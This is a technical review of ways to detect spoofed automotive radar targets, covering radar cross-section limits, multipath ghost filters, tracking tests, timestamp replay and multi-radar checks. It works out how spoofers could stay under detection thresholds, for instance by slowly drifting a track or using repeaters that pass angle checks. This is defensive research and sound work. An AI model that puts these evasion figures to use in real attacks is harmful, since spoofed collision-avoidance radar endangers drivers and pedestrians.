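A test of absolute RCS requires reference values from real objects. In *Passenger Vehicle Surrogate Test Target Radar Return Repeatability*, Zeits, Nagy and colleagues (2025) measured nine vehicles with two commercial radars for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. They compared the results with the ISO limits for dummy cars at 30 m.

| Viewing angle | RCS limits |
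|---|---|
| 10° from the front | −4 to 14 dBsm |
| 30° from the front | −6 to 8 dBsm |
| 60° from the front | −5 to 12 dBsm |
| 80° from the front | −2 to 20 dBsm |
| Side, 90° | 13 to 30 dBsm |
| 150° from the front | −5 to 12 dBsm |
| Rear, 180° | 2 to 25 dBsm |

The limits span 36 dB, a factor of 4,000, even though they apply to readings smoothed and averaged over three radar heights. When a car seen from the side turns by 10°, its RCS can drop by 12.5 dB, judging by the midpoints of the limits. This is more than the repeater's 5 dB drift, so a test for constant RCS has to account for the direction the car faces.

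The five passenger vehicles, from a hatchback to a pickup, stayed within the limits for 97% to 100% of readings. A tractor with a trailer did so for only 23% and 25% of readings on the two radars, and a school bus for 46% and 41%. A check that applied the car limits to every vehicle would reject many genuine lorries and buses.

Measured RCS also changes with distance. Euro NCAP's *Global Vehicle Target Specification* (2018), written for the dummy cars in European safety tests, sets the rear RCS at 16 ± 6 dBsm at long range. Closer in, the radar no longer sees the whole height of the car, and the expected value falls:

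- Bosch radar: 16 − 0.004(48 − R)² for R below 48 m
- Continental radar: 16 − 0.015(34 − R)² for R below 34 m

From 20 m to 10 m, the Continental curve drops 5.7 dB. If the received power follows this curve, a real car's echo gains only 6.3 dB as the distance halves, almost the same as the signal from a fixed-power transmitter. General Motors' ratio γ has the same problem. For a car closing at 10 m/s, it would fall below 0.98 at about 28 m on the Continental curve and 26 m on the Bosch curve, even without fluctuation. Both checks would need a correction for each radar model at the distances where emergency braking matters most.

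The ±6 dB limits are also loose enough for an attacker to meet without adjusting the repeater's gain. If a repeater equivalent to 6.5 dBsm creates a false target 20 m behind itself, the target's apparent radar cross-section stays between 10 and 22 dBsm as the distance to the repeater falls from 90 m to 14 m.

Pedestrians reflect radar more weakly and less predictably than cars. The ITU's radar cross-section for a pedestrian is 0.0316 m² (−15 dBsm), which is 31 dB below that of the rear of Euro NCAP's dummy car. In *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured adult and child mannequins from 40 m to 4 m in ten sessions and compared the readings with example limits from another ISO standard. With the adult mannequin facing the Bosch radar at a single height, between 7% and 100% of readings fell within the limits, depending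 on the session. Because calibration stayed steady, they attribute the variation to the mannequins.

The radars needed different calibration corrections, about 9 dB for the Continental and 3 dB for the Bosch. The error in an uncalibrated radar's RCS could therefore exceed the 7 dB that the repeater adds at 40 m. Tests of how RCS changes avoid this problem because a constant error cancels out.

### Fluctuation and road reflections

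Fluctuation in the apparent RCS hides slow drifts. If the victim closes on the repeater at 10 m/s, the 5 dB rise between 40 m and 20 m takes two seconds, or 40 frames, and a line fitted to the apparent RCS rises by about 2.4 dB per second. For a genuine target with independent fluctuation, the fitted slope has a standard deviation of 1.5 dB per second, so about 6% of genuine targets would show a rise at least that steep by chance.

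Road reflections are harder to average out, because they change gradually with distance. Part of the signal bounces off the road and travels slightly farther than the direct signal, by about 2h₁h₂/R, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the reflecting point. The bounce reverses the signal's phase, so the two-way power changes by a factor of

|1 − ρ exp(−4πi h₁h₂/(λR))|⁴,

where ρ is the amplitude of the road reflection relative to the direct signal. With both heights at 0.5 m and ρ at 0.5, a point reflector's echo is 12 dB too weak at 64 m and 7 dB too strong at 51 m. Its apparent RCS rises by 19 dB in 13 m. A one-way transmitter has half this swing in decibels. A car has reflecting points at many heights, which partly evens out the fading, but a small target may have only one strong point.

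This is why Euro NCAP warns against measuring RCS at a fixed distance and instead fits a curve to a whole approach. Rossman and colleagues also repeated their measurements at three radar heights and averaged them. After averaging, all the Bosch readings of the adult facing the radar were within the limits in nine of the ten sessions. The sessions took place on different days, so the improvement may not be due to the heights alone. A car's radar has one fixed height, so it must rely on its own movement to average out the fading.

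### Expected RCS for each kind of object

A check could narrow the limits by learning a separate distribution of RCS for each object class and viewing angle. It would score a target by how many standard deviations its apparent RCS is from the class average. No published anti-spoofing method appears to do this for road users.

The closest work is *Statistical Approach for Automotive Radar Self-Diagnostics* (Petrov, Krasnov and Yarovoy, 2019), which treats a lamppost's RCS as a random value with a known distribution and uses it to estimate how much sensitivity a radar has lost, for example to water or dirt on the bumper. In simulation, a few tens of lampposts at mapped positions were enough to estimate the radar's gain to within 10%. Lampposts around Delft stand 30 to 70 m apart, so this would take a kilometre or two of road. The method could keep an absolute RCS test calibrated, but the paper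 assumes the distribution instead of learning it from measurements.

Class-based limits also depend on the class label. If the label comes from the network under attack, an attacker who makes the network classify a car as a pedestrian also changes which RCS limits the check applies. A 31 dB difference between the car's RCS and a pedestrian's would still expose a crude attack, but limits narrow enough to catch a careful one could also reject real pedestrians.

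## Multipath ghosts and what they say about false targets

The velocity and signal-strength checks apply to each target separately. A target's surroundings provide further evidence, because walls, guardrails and parked cars reflect a 4 mm wave much as a mirror reflects light. Engineers have built filters to remove the multipath ghosts these reflections create, and the same filters might seem useful against a spoofer's false targets.

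### Where a flat wall puts the ghosts

Suppose a flat wall runs parallel to the radar's forward axis, at a distance a to the right. An object is at distance R and angle θ, with angles to the right positive. Roos and colleagues give the distance and angle of its mirror image:

R′ = √(R² + 4a² − 4aR sin θ), θ′ = arctan((2a − R sin θ)/(R cos θ)).

A signal that travels between the radar and the object by way of the wall covers the distance R′, which equals the straight-line distance to the object's mirror image. The radar halves the total path length to get the range and takes the direction from the last leg. The Doppler velocity is half the rate at which the total path length grows.

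The table uses the scene that Roos and colleagues simulated, with a car 29 m ahead and 10 m to the left, and a wall 5 m to the right. It assumes a stationary radar and a car driving away at 10 m/s, heading 15° to the right of straight ahead.

| Order of bounces | Range | In the example | Direction | Doppler velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (direct echo) | R | 30.7 m | 19° left | 8.3 m/s |
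| Wall–target | (R + R′)/2 | 33.0 m | 19° left | 7.4 m/s |
| Target–wall | (R + R′)/2 | 33.0 m | 35° right | 7.4 m/s |
| Wall–target–wall | R′ | 35.2 m | 35° right | 6.5 m/s |
| Target–wall–target | R + a − R sin θ | 45.7 m | 19° left | 5.7 m/s |

Measurements in *Indoor mmWave Radar Ghost Suppression* support the model. A small indoor radar detected one ghost at the mirror position behind the wall and two more at about equal distances from the radar, farther away than the real target but closer than the mirror image. *RISE* (2025) uses all four ghosts to infer where a room's walls are.

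A ghost always appears farther away than the object that causes it, because every indirect path is longer than the direct one. Its Doppler velocity and range rate both come from the same changing path, so they agree, and the ghost passes the range-rate check. *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a review, describes ghosts as hard to remove with traditional detection methods because they move much like the real target.

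### Comparing heading with motion

Roos and colleagues look for a vehicle whose apparent heading disagrees with its apparent motion. The radar has to be fine enough to detect several points on one car. Their method fits a rectangle to the points to get the heading, and calculates the motion from the spread of Doppler velocities. If the car moves at (vₓ, v_y) without turning, a point at angle θᵢ has the Doppler velocity

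vᵢ = vₓ sin θᵢ + v_y cos θᵢ,

so points at different angles determine both components. A turning car adds a third unknown, its yaw rate, and solving for all three takes a second radar at another position.

They simulated two drives past the wall. In the straight drive, the real car had an estimated heading of 74° and a direction of motion of 76°, both measured from the sideways axis. For the target–wall ghost, the angles were 98° and 59°. When the car was turning, the angles were 70° and 73° for the real car, and 93° and 25° for the ghost.

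The mirror formulas give almost the same result for the ghost in the straight drive, 99° and 60°. They also show that the mismatch depends on the second radar. An estimate from a single radar, assuming straight motion, would put the ghost's direction of motion between about 95° and 102°, depending on which parts of the car reflect, which is too close to the heading to raise suspicion.

The wall–target–wall ghost passes the check even with two radars because it is an exact mirror image, so its heading and motion are reversed together and still agree. The method is also unreliable for real cars when detections are sparse. Karlsson and Kindlund (2025) point out in *PRED-RAG* that unevenly scattered points can make the fitted heading badly wrong. A pedestrian rarely gives enough points to fit a heading. Two simulated drives past one wall are too few to estimate error rates.

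### Comparing departure and arrival angles

Many car radars transmit from several antennas, using signals that the receiver can separate. Phase differences between the transmitting antennas give an echo's direction of departure, and phase differences between the receiving antennas give its direction of arrival. These directions are equal for a direct echo, but the signal that produces the wall–target ghost in the example leaves 35° to the right and returns from 19° to the left.

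Comparing the angles of departure and arrival detects only ghosts with two bounces. In the wall–target–wall and target–wall–target cases, the signal returns along the same path it went out on, so the two angles match and the comparison misses the ghost. Karlsson and Kindlund give this as the main weakness of such filters.

Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, present a method called TIGRE for estimating both angles in noisy data. It fills a grid X, in which X_gq is the strength of the signal that arrives from direction g after departing in direction q. Direct echoes lie on the diagonal. Many different grids fit a noisy measurement about equally well, so TIGRE adds a penalty for each cell:

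λ |X_gq|² / (|X_gg|² + |X_qq|² + ε).

The two strengths in the denominator come from the previous round of the calculation, and ε is a small constant. If neither direction contains a direct echo, the denominator is close to zero and the penalty is very large. A ghost therefore stays in the grid only if a real target lies in its direction of departure or arrival. The calculation starts from the best fit without ghosts and then updates every cell until the grid stops changing.

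Kweon and Monga simulated eight transmitting and eight receiving antennas at an SNR of 10 dB. Each target had a strength of 1, and its two ghosts had strengths of 0.7 and 0.5. The table compares the squared error of TIGRE's grid with that of an older method, MP-IAA. The last column shows the error of a grid filled with zeros.

| Targets | TIGRE | MP-IAA | Empty grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 4.58 | 1.74 |
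| 2 | 0.86 | 4.69 | 3.48 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 5.62 | 5.22 |

MP-IAA did worse than an empty grid in all three cases, so outperforming it is weak evidence of accuracy. TIGRE's error is still between a quarter and a third of the total signal energy. Much of its advantage comes from its starting point, as its error for one target was 3.06 with a random start.

Each estimate took between 1.2 and 2.1 seconds, while the example radar produces a frame every 50 milliseconds. Kweon and Monga do not report how many ghosts a filter based on the grid would catch, or how many real targets it would discard. *Detection of Ghost Targets for Automotive Radar in the Presence of Multipath* (2024) also estimates direct and indirect paths together, assuming there are only a few, and supports its simulations with experiments.

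### Searching the scene for a reflector

Karlsson and Kindlund wrote their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, with an adviser at the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Their algorithm treats every tracked object as a possible ghost and searches for a reflector and a real object that would explain it.

1. It sorts the detections into a grid by distance and direction. It also predicts where stationary detections will be over the next four scans, so that a guardrail still counts if the radar misses it once.
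2. For a suspect at distance g, it looks in the same direction for a nearer detection, at distance b, that the radar sees directly. This could be the last reflection point.
3. It works out where the real object would have to be. If the signal bounced twice, the object's distances to the radar and to the reflection point must add up to 2g − b, which puts it on an ellipse. If the signal bounced three times, the object must lie on a circle of radius g − b around the reflection point.
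4. If there is a tracked object in one of those places, the algorithm calculates the Doppler velocity that its ghost should have. The closer this is to the suspect's measured velocity, the more likely the suspect is a ghost.

They compared the algorithm on 12 simulated traffic scenes with an earlier method by Longman and colleagues, which infers the reflecting surface from the recent positions of pairs of objects. The results below are for high-priority objects, meaning moving objects up to 50 m ahead and 14 m to either side. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were ghosts, and recall is the share of ghosts that the method flagged.

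| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRED-RAG | 94.43% | 96.43% | 94.72% |
| Baseline | 39.26% | 90.07% | 4.74% |

The gap in accuracy looks larger than it is. These rates imply that about 63% of the high-priority objects were ghosts, so a method that flagged everything would score 63%, and one that flagged nothing, as the baseline nearly did, would score 37%. On four simpler scenes, both methods scored 100%.

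The same rates imply that PRED-RAG flagged about 6% of genuine high-priority objects. If only one object in 20 were a ghost, more than half of the objects it flagged would be genuine. Karlsson and Kindlund acknowledge that their simulation produces far more ghosts than a real road would.

The simulated radar also had no measurement noise, and the traffic was cars and trucks, mostly moving at similar constant speeds. The algorithm sorts its candidate explanations into 16 categories, by number of bounces and by which objects are moving. In most categories, it did best by giving every candidate the same answer, so the velocity comparison added little for this data.

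### Classifiers trained on labelled ghosts

Karlsson and Kindlund used simulations because they knew of no public dataset with labelled ghosts, but *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) had already provided one. It contains 71 minutes of recordings from a stationary car with two 77 GHz radars. In each of the 111 sequences, a pedestrian or cyclist moves away and comes back past reflecting surfaces such as house walls, parked cars or a guardrail. Of 35 million radar points, about 600,000 belong to real objects and 100,000 to ghosts. The annotators used a tool that calculated where ghosts from each wall should appear.

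Kraus and colleagues trained PointNet++, a network that processes point clouds directly, on three frames at a time and tested it in places that were not in the training data. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73% on ghosts when all three labelled kinds formed a single class. With separate classes, it scored 72% on wall–target ghosts, 61% on target–wall ghosts and 52% on wall–target–wall ghosts, which are exact mirror images and which the geometry suggests should be the hardest to recognise.

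Training networks to recognise ghosts slightly weakened their detection of real objects, with the F1 score falling from 95% without ghost labels to 91% with a single ghost class. Without Doppler velocity as an input, the F1 score fell to about 60% for real objects and to about 15% or less for ghosts. In networks trained without ghost labels, ghosts caused between 40% and 60% of false detections.

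The group's earlier study, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar*, shows how the choice of labels affects errors. A network trained only on ghosts and background found 5,949 ghost points but also labelled 2,248 real points as ghosts. Adding labels for real objects reduced the mislabelled real points to 953, but also reduced the ghost points found to 4,546.

Lidar can supply some of the missing context. In *Radar Ghost Target Detection via Multimodal Transformers*, Wang, Giebenhain and colleagues (2021) combine radar points with nearby lidar points, and their network learns to associate each ghost with the real target it mirrors. They report a large improvement over their baseline on nuScenes, a public driving dataset.

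### How a ghost filter would treat a false target

None of these studies ran its filter against a deliberate attack, so what follows is reasoning from the way each filter works.

A scene-based filter flags a detection as a ghost when a reflector and a real object explain it. A false target on an open road has no such explanation. Komissarov and Wool simulated a car ahead that seems to make an emergency stop, with the measured distance falling from 60 m to zero in about 3.5 seconds. The false target soon appears closer than the real car, which a reflection from that car could not do. PRED-RAG would find no reflector in front of the false target, so it would classify the target as real. It would catch a false target only if the attacker happened to place it where a ghost could appear, with a matching velocity.

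A heading test cannot be used if the false target is a single point. It is harder to predict how a trained classifier would respond, because its training data contains natural ghosts but no false targets. A good copy of a car's echo may well look more like the real objects in that data than like the ghosts.

Comparing departure and arrival angles is more promising. If the radar's transmitting antennas take turns, a real echo's phase changes from one antenna to the next, depending on the object's direction. A spoofer that generates its own chirps and ignores the antenna sequence doesn't reproduce this change, so the radar calculates a departure angle of zero, or straight ahead. If the spoofer is 20° to the side, the arrival angle is 20° and the mismatch exposes it. But a spoofer directly ahead passes this check, which is where a false target is most likely to cause hard braking. A repeater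 passes from any direction because it returns each antenna's signal with the phase it received.

Ordean and Garcia mention a defence based on a similar idea, in which the radar rejects any reflection it cannot pair with a transmitted beam. The defence is aimed at attackers, not multipath ghosts.

### Secondary reflections as evidence of a real object

A ghost can also be evidence that a target is real. A real car 50 m ahead, with a guardrail 5 m to the right, should produce a target–wall ghost at 50.5 m and 11° to the right. A false target at the same place reflects nothing, so it cannot produce that ghost.

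However, the spoofer's own signal also bounces off the guardrail. If the attacker is 30 m ahead and creates a false target at 50 m, the reflected copy appears at 50.8 m and 18° to the right. The copy's direction depends on where the transmitter is, so it could reveal the attacker's real distance. The radars that Kraus and colleagues used can separate angles 1.8° apart, so they should resolve the 7° difference between this copy and the reflection of a real object at 50 m. The eight-receiver radar, with a resolution of 14°, could not separate two echoes that close, but it might still measure the direction of a single strong echo accurately enough. There appears to be no published test of this idea.

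Requiring a ghost would be a mistake, because real objects often have none. Kraus and colleagues chose scenes with good reflectors, but still labelled only 3,157 wall–target, 2,764 target–wall and 2,332 wall–target–wall clusters, compared with 17,502 clusters of at least three points from real pedestrians. Even if every ghost appeared in a different frame, more than half of the pedestrian clusters had no ghost of these three kinds. On an open road without walls, guardrails or other vehicles, the proportion without ghosts would be close to 100%. A check could therefore increase the confidence score of a target that has a well-placed ghost, but should not lower the score of one that has none.

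### Radar shadows

A real vehicle also blocks part of the signal, which weakens the echoes from whatever is behind it, while a false target blocks nothing. If a truck appears 30 m ahead but a low sign directly behind it still returns its full echo, the truck may be false.

De Trogoff du Boisguezennec, Ramtoula and De Martini (2026) provide evidence in *Beyond a Shadow of a Doubt* that radar shadows follow predictable geometry. A car casts a shadow on the ground around its own roof-mounted radar, and they found that the shadow's edge matched the outline predicted from a computer model of the car. They then used the shadow to measure how far nearby poles leaned. In an ideal simulation the average error was below 0.1°, but a pole 20 cm thick raised it to about 3° or 4°.

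The experiment by de Trogoff du Boisguezennec and colleagues with a real radar shows how difficult a shadow test would be on the road. The scene was static, and they combined 16 frames, or four seconds of data, to get a stable outline. Strong echoes smeared outwards in range, which blurs the boundary where a shadow begins. The researchers did not study the shadows of other vehicles or any kind of spoofing.

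Traffic also makes the shadow test less reliable, because a real vehicle's shadow is incomplete. Kraus and colleagues note that a radar can detect a hidden car through reflections off the road surface beneath the vehicle in front, at almost its true position. An echo from behind a truck is therefore weak evidence that the truck is a false target. On an empty road, there may be nothing behind the truck for it to hide, and a pedestrian blocks so little of the beam that the test would rarely apply.

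## Coherence over successive frames

A false target also needs a plausible history, which takes several frames to check. Real objects come into view at long range, at the edge of the radar's field of view or from behind something, and they stay visible until they leave or something hides them. A car cannot brake at 3 g, and an object does not change type from pedestrian to lorry.

Some of these rules are too weak to reject a target on their own. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van appears 10 m ahead with no history, so a radar cannot ignore every target that appears suddenly. A disappearance is better evidence of an attack, but only for strong targets. The example radar misses the car at 50 m in 0.3% of frames. If misses were independent, five in a row would happen about once in four trillion tries. In practice they happen somewhat more often, because road reflections can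 weaken an echo for many frames. For the pedestrian at 100 m, five misses in a row happen 19% of the time.

Limits on acceleration are easier to test with Doppler velocity than with range. Braking at 10 m/s² for one 50 ms frame interval moves a car only 1.25 cm from its constant-speed position, far less than the 10 cm range error, but changes its Doppler velocity by 0.5 m/s, which is more than one velocity cell. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) applies motion limits to vehicles that report their own positions. Its score takes the distance from the reported position to the nearest one the vehicle could have reached, subtracts a small constant at each step, and adds up the results over time.

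A competent attacker stays within such limits. If both cars start at the same speed, the emergency stop that Komissarov and Wool simulated requires a steady deceleration of 9.8 m/s², which good tyres can achieve on a dry road.

### Confirmation after M detections in N frames

The simplest test over time is M-of-N confirmation. The tracker starts a tentative track at the first detection and confirms it only if it finds the target in at least M of N successive frames. If the radar detects the target in each frame with probability p, independently, the chance of confirmation in one window is

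P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(N−k), summed from k = M to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of N.

With a 3-of-5 rule, this removes nearly all false alarms caused by noise. The example radar produces about one such false alarm a second. Suppose the tracker accepts a follow-up detection anywhere within 100 cells of the first. The probability that noise causes a detection in that area is 1 in 10,000 per frame, and the probability that it does so in two of the next four frames is 6 in 100 million. The radar would therefore confirm a false track about once every six months.

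The rule delays confirmation by 100 to 200 ms after the first detection, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 to 2.8 m. The delay is longer for faint targets.

A spoofer is much harder to stop than noise because it can keep trying. If its false target appears in only 30% of frames, the chance of confirmation is 16% in one window but 51% over four separate windows, which take one second. Trackers keep a confirmed track alive through a few missed detections, so Zhang and colleagues treat tracking as a step that can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. They add that the false object need not be close. In their lidar example, a false vehicle moving at medium range creates a lasting track, the prediction software extends its path into the victim's lane, and the car brakes hard.

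### Prediction errors and cumulative tests

A tracking filter, usually a Kalman filter, predicts each measurement from the track so far, then moves its estimate part of the way towards the value the radar actually measures. The difference between the two values, ν, is the prediction error. Its expected covariance Σ combines the uncertainty of the prediction with that of the measurement. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, score each error as

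z = νᵀ Σ⁻¹ ν.

For a single measured quantity, z is the squared error divided by its variance. If the errors are normally distributed, z follows a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measured quantities. The test raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold α. When the radar measures range and Doppler velocity, m is 2 and the probability that z exceeds α for a genuine target is e^(−α/2). An α of 9.2 gives a false alarm in 1% of frames, or one every five seconds for each tracked object. Reducing this to one false alarm an hour requires an α of 22.4.

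A test this tolerant misses small errors, even if they persist for a long time. The cumulative sum test, CUSUM, adds them up:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b).

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then restarts from zero. Murguia and Ruths prove that the sum stays bounded without an attack if b is larger than m, the average value of z. Squaring discards the direction of the error, however. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (2017) uses a two-sided CUSUM, which in its usual form keeps one sum for positive errors and another for negative ones. With u as the error in standard deviations, the positive sum is

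gₖ = max(0, gₖ₋₁ + uₖ − κ).

Suppose the example radar tracks a car by range alone, with a filter that corrects the distance by 40% of each error and the velocity by 10% of the error divided by the frame interval. The prediction error then has a standard deviation of 13 cm. An acceleration that the filter doesn't model keeps the error on one side of zero. The table compares the two tests' average delays after the error has built up, with each test set to one false alarm an hour. The cumulative test uses κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 10. The distances are for a car travelling at 50 km/h.

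| Persistent error | Acceleration that causes it | Single-frame test | Cumulative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 5.2 m/s² | 119,000 ms (1.7 km) | 1,020 ms (14 m) |
| 2 standard deviations | 10.3 m/s² | 5,200 ms (72 m) | 360 ms (5 m) |
| 3 standard deviations | 15.5 m/s² | 560 ms (8 m) | 220 ms (3 m) |

The cumulative test detects small errors far faster, but its main problem is that genuine braking can also trigger it. As the second column shows, a real car braking at 5.2 m/s² causes the same error as the attack in the first row. A car braking at 8 m/s² would trigger the test after about half a second.

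Trackers also use the single-frame test as a gate to decide which detections belong to a track. If the gate is three standard deviations wide, it discards about 6% of the echoes from a car that brakes steadily at 8 m/s². Each discarded echo leaves the prediction further from the car, and the chance of discarding the next one rises to at least 15%. The tracker can therefore lose a real object just when that object becomes dangerous. Engineers can tune the filter for stronger acceleration or run several motion models side by side, but either change also lets an attacker fake a wider range of motion without failing the test.

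Prediction errors also grow when nothing is wrong with the target, for example when the car hits a pothole and the radar shakes. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019), which tests position messages sent between vehicles, warns that judging each vehicle by its own deviation causes many false alarms. It instead looks for vehicles whose deviation stands out from their neighbours'. A radar tracker could compare its tracks in the same way, since a pothole disturbs all of them at once while a spoofer usually disturbs one.

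### Slow drift

An attacker who knows the filter can pull a track away gradually. A sudden jump is difficult because the filter corrects its estimate by only a fraction K of each error. If K is 0.4, moving the estimate by 2 m in one step requires a measurement that is 5 m off. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) derives a similar minimum error for spoofed speed readings in a cruise controller, and notes that a series of smaller violations can shrink the gap to the car ahead until the two cars collide.

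In the example above, an attacker could keep the error at half a standard deviation, the amount κ that the cumulative test subtracts in each frame. The track would then accelerate away from the real car at 2.6 m/s², putting it 5 m off after two seconds and 12 m off after three. If the attacker could also cancel the receiver's noise, the test would never raise an alarm. A radio spoofer cannot cancel that noise, but it would still have about six seconds on average before the alarm.

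Murguia and Ruths calculate how far an attacker with complete knowledge can push an estimate without raising an alarm. In the long run, this limit is √(α/b) times as large under the chi-squared test as under CUSUM. They say this factor is at least 2 for two measured quantities and false-alarm rates of 1% to 10%, but their formula gives 1.5 to 2.1. At one false alarm an hour, the factor would be about 3.3.

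These limits exist only for systems in which errors die out by themselves, such as the chemical reactor that Murguia and Ruths simulated. A car has no natural position to return to, so an error in its predicted position stays until a measurement corrects it. If the attacker controls every measurement, the track can drift without limit.

Ma, Sharp and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Attacks on Kalman Filter-based Forward Collision Warning Systems*, attacked a simulated tracker that combines camera and radar measurements of the vehicle ahead. They changed only the camera's measurements, by a limited amount per step, and kept distances between 0 and 75 m and velocities within ±30 m/s. At each step, the attack predicts the coming measurements, calculates the best sequence of changes and applies only the first. It produced the intended false or missing warnings with 25 steps (1.25 seconds) of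 preparation, but failed without any.

The attack succeeded against the tracker even though the radar measurements were unaltered, and the same method could alter radar data instead. But the attack's constraints do not limit the prediction error, so a chi-squared or cumulative test might have detected some of the changes.

A radar can use two other clues. If the attacker shifts only the delay, the range rate in the example differs from the Doppler velocity by 2.6 m/s after one second, which the range-rate check would detect. The real car's echo also remains on the range-Doppler map unless the attacker masks it. As the false echo moves away, one detected object becomes two, and the radar can start a new track on the real one. Radars that follow a single target through a narrow range window, like those in the range-gate pull-off attacks described earlier, lose the real car's echo.

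### Networks and learned detectors

A neural network that receives several frames could learn these rules from data, but ordinary training does not make it do so, because recordings of normal traffic contain no examples of impossible motion for it to learn to reject. Short sequences also contain little information about motion. Kraus and colleagues gave their network three frames at a time. On the example radar, three frames span 100 ms, and a velocity calculated from the distances measured in them has a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s. Longer sequences don't guarantee robustness either. Ozbulak and colleagues fooled a gesture network that took 50 frames by altering only the padding.

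Another approach is to train a separate detector on normal tracks and flag whatever doesn't fit. *RadArnomaly* (Cohen, Levy and colleagues, 2021) did this with 90,243 messages from four operational radars that track objects in the air and on the ground. The attacker in this study alters messages on their way from the radar to the systems that use them, rather than transmitting anything.

One part of the detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses each message and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs normal messages well and altered ones badly, and the detector averages the errors over a whole track. The other part uses the previous five messages to predict the time until the next one, so that it can detect when an attacker has deleted messages. Cohen and colleagues trained the detector on data from three radars and tested it on the fourth, with simulated attacks.

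| Attack | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Changed object type | 76% | 2.8% |
| Changed friend-or-foe category | 91% | 2.8% |
| Changed alert flag | 96% | 2.8% |
| At least ten messages deleted, where the track was long enough | 90% | 2.3% |

The test in the first row comes closest to checking whether an object moves like its class. The detector worked on a radar it had not been trained on, which is encouraging, but the false-alarm rates are high for a car. At 20 frames a second, a 2.3% rate means a false alarm about every two seconds for each object. In the deletion test, only about one message in 150 followed a gap, so roughly four out of five alarms would have been false. Waiting for five earlier messages would take a car radar 250 ms. Cohen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the detector.

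Lidar work provides a closer precedent for detecting false objects on the road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where objects should be from their earlier motion and compares the prediction with the lidar detector's output. It detected spoofed cars with a success rate of 98% and a recall of 91%, and ran at 41 frames a second. *ADoPT* (2023) compares individual lidar points over time and reports fewer false alarms and more detections than earlier methods.

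Both defenses were designed for objects injected into single frames, and their papers leave attacks over successive frames to future work. M-of-N confirmation already stops most single-frame attacks on a radar, so the high detection rates are weak evidence that either defense would catch a spoofer that sustains a false object over successive frames. Comparing predicted with detected objects should transfer to radar, where Doppler velocity makes the prediction more accurate. Comparing individual points will be harder, because a radar returns few points per object and they jump between reflecting parts of the object.

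### Timestamps

All these tests calculate motion from the times attached to the frames, and an attacker inside the vehicle's network can falsify those times. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues present DejaVu, an attack that passes off old camera or lidar data as current. The attacker can disturb the clock synchronisation, forge timestamps, or resend genuine messages with new times.

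In one test, a network detected and tracked cars from camera and lidar recordings made at about 10 frames a second. Its tracking score fell from 82.1 to 22.1 out of 100 when the camera ran three frames late, but was still 80.9 when both sensors ran five frames late. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 m in those five frames, so the score apparently does not penalise late results. The tracks remained coherent because every measurement was late by the same amount, and a chi-squared or cumulative test would not have flagged them.

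In a simulated city, Shahriar and colleagues sent old lidar scans just before the genuine ones were due. The car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on, and in another run it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test the attack on a real car. It also requires access to the vehicle's network, which a roadside radio spoofer doesn't have.

They also explain why existing consistency checks would miss it. PercepGuard, which tests whether an object's motion fits its class, accepts replayed data because the recorded motion is real. PhyScout, which looks for conflicts between sensors, misses delays within the tolerance for matching their frames.

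The delay in DejaVu would also affect a radar, though DejaVu did not involve one. If radar frames arrive 100 ms late with current timestamps, a car closing at 20 m/s appears 2 m farther away than it is. The range-rate check finds no mismatch while the delay is constant, but a growing delay makes the range appear to change more slowly than the Doppler velocity implies, because the radar measures that velocity within each frame. A delay that grows by 5 ms per frame makes a range rate of 10 m/s appear to be 9 m/s, which the half-second check can detect. A delay that grows by 0.5 ms per frame causes a mismatch of only 0.1 m/s, but after 20 seconds the frames are 200 ms late.

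Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed timestamps from hardware clocks, message counters that can only increase, and comparisons with the car's own motion sensors. Radar suits the last of these because the Doppler velocity of stationary objects straight ahead equals the car's speed. When the car brakes at 8 m/s², a 100 ms old frame shows a speed 0.8 m/s too high, or two velocity cells. The comparison doesn't work at constant speed, when old and current frames show the same speed.

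## Agreement among several radars

A spoofer can give its false target a plausible range, speed, strength and history, but it still transmits from one place. A radar takes a target's direction from the incoming signal, so the false target always appears on the line from the radar through the spoofer. Two radars at different places on a car have different lines to the same spoofer, and those lines cross only at the spoofer. If the false target is nearer or farther than the spoofer, the radars put it in two different positions.

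### Where two radars place one false target

Suppose two radars are a baseline b apart on the front bumper, and the spoofer is a distance D ahead of the midpoint between them. Its delay adds a range s, so each radar measures about D + s. The left radar's line to the spoofer moves b/2 to the right over the distance D. Over the added distance s it moves another bs/(2D) to the right. The right radar's line ends equally far to the left, so the two positions disagree by

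Δ = bs/D.

Suppose two radars are 1.5 m apart and a spoofer 20 m away adds 20 m of range. The radars then place the false target about 40 m away, at positions that differ by 1.5 m. An angle error of one degree moves a target at that distance by 0.7 m. If each radar has an independent angle error with a standard deviation of one degree, the difference between their measured positions has a standard deviation of 0.99 m. A threshold of three standard deviations, as in the range-rate check, would catch only 7% of these false targets in a single frame.

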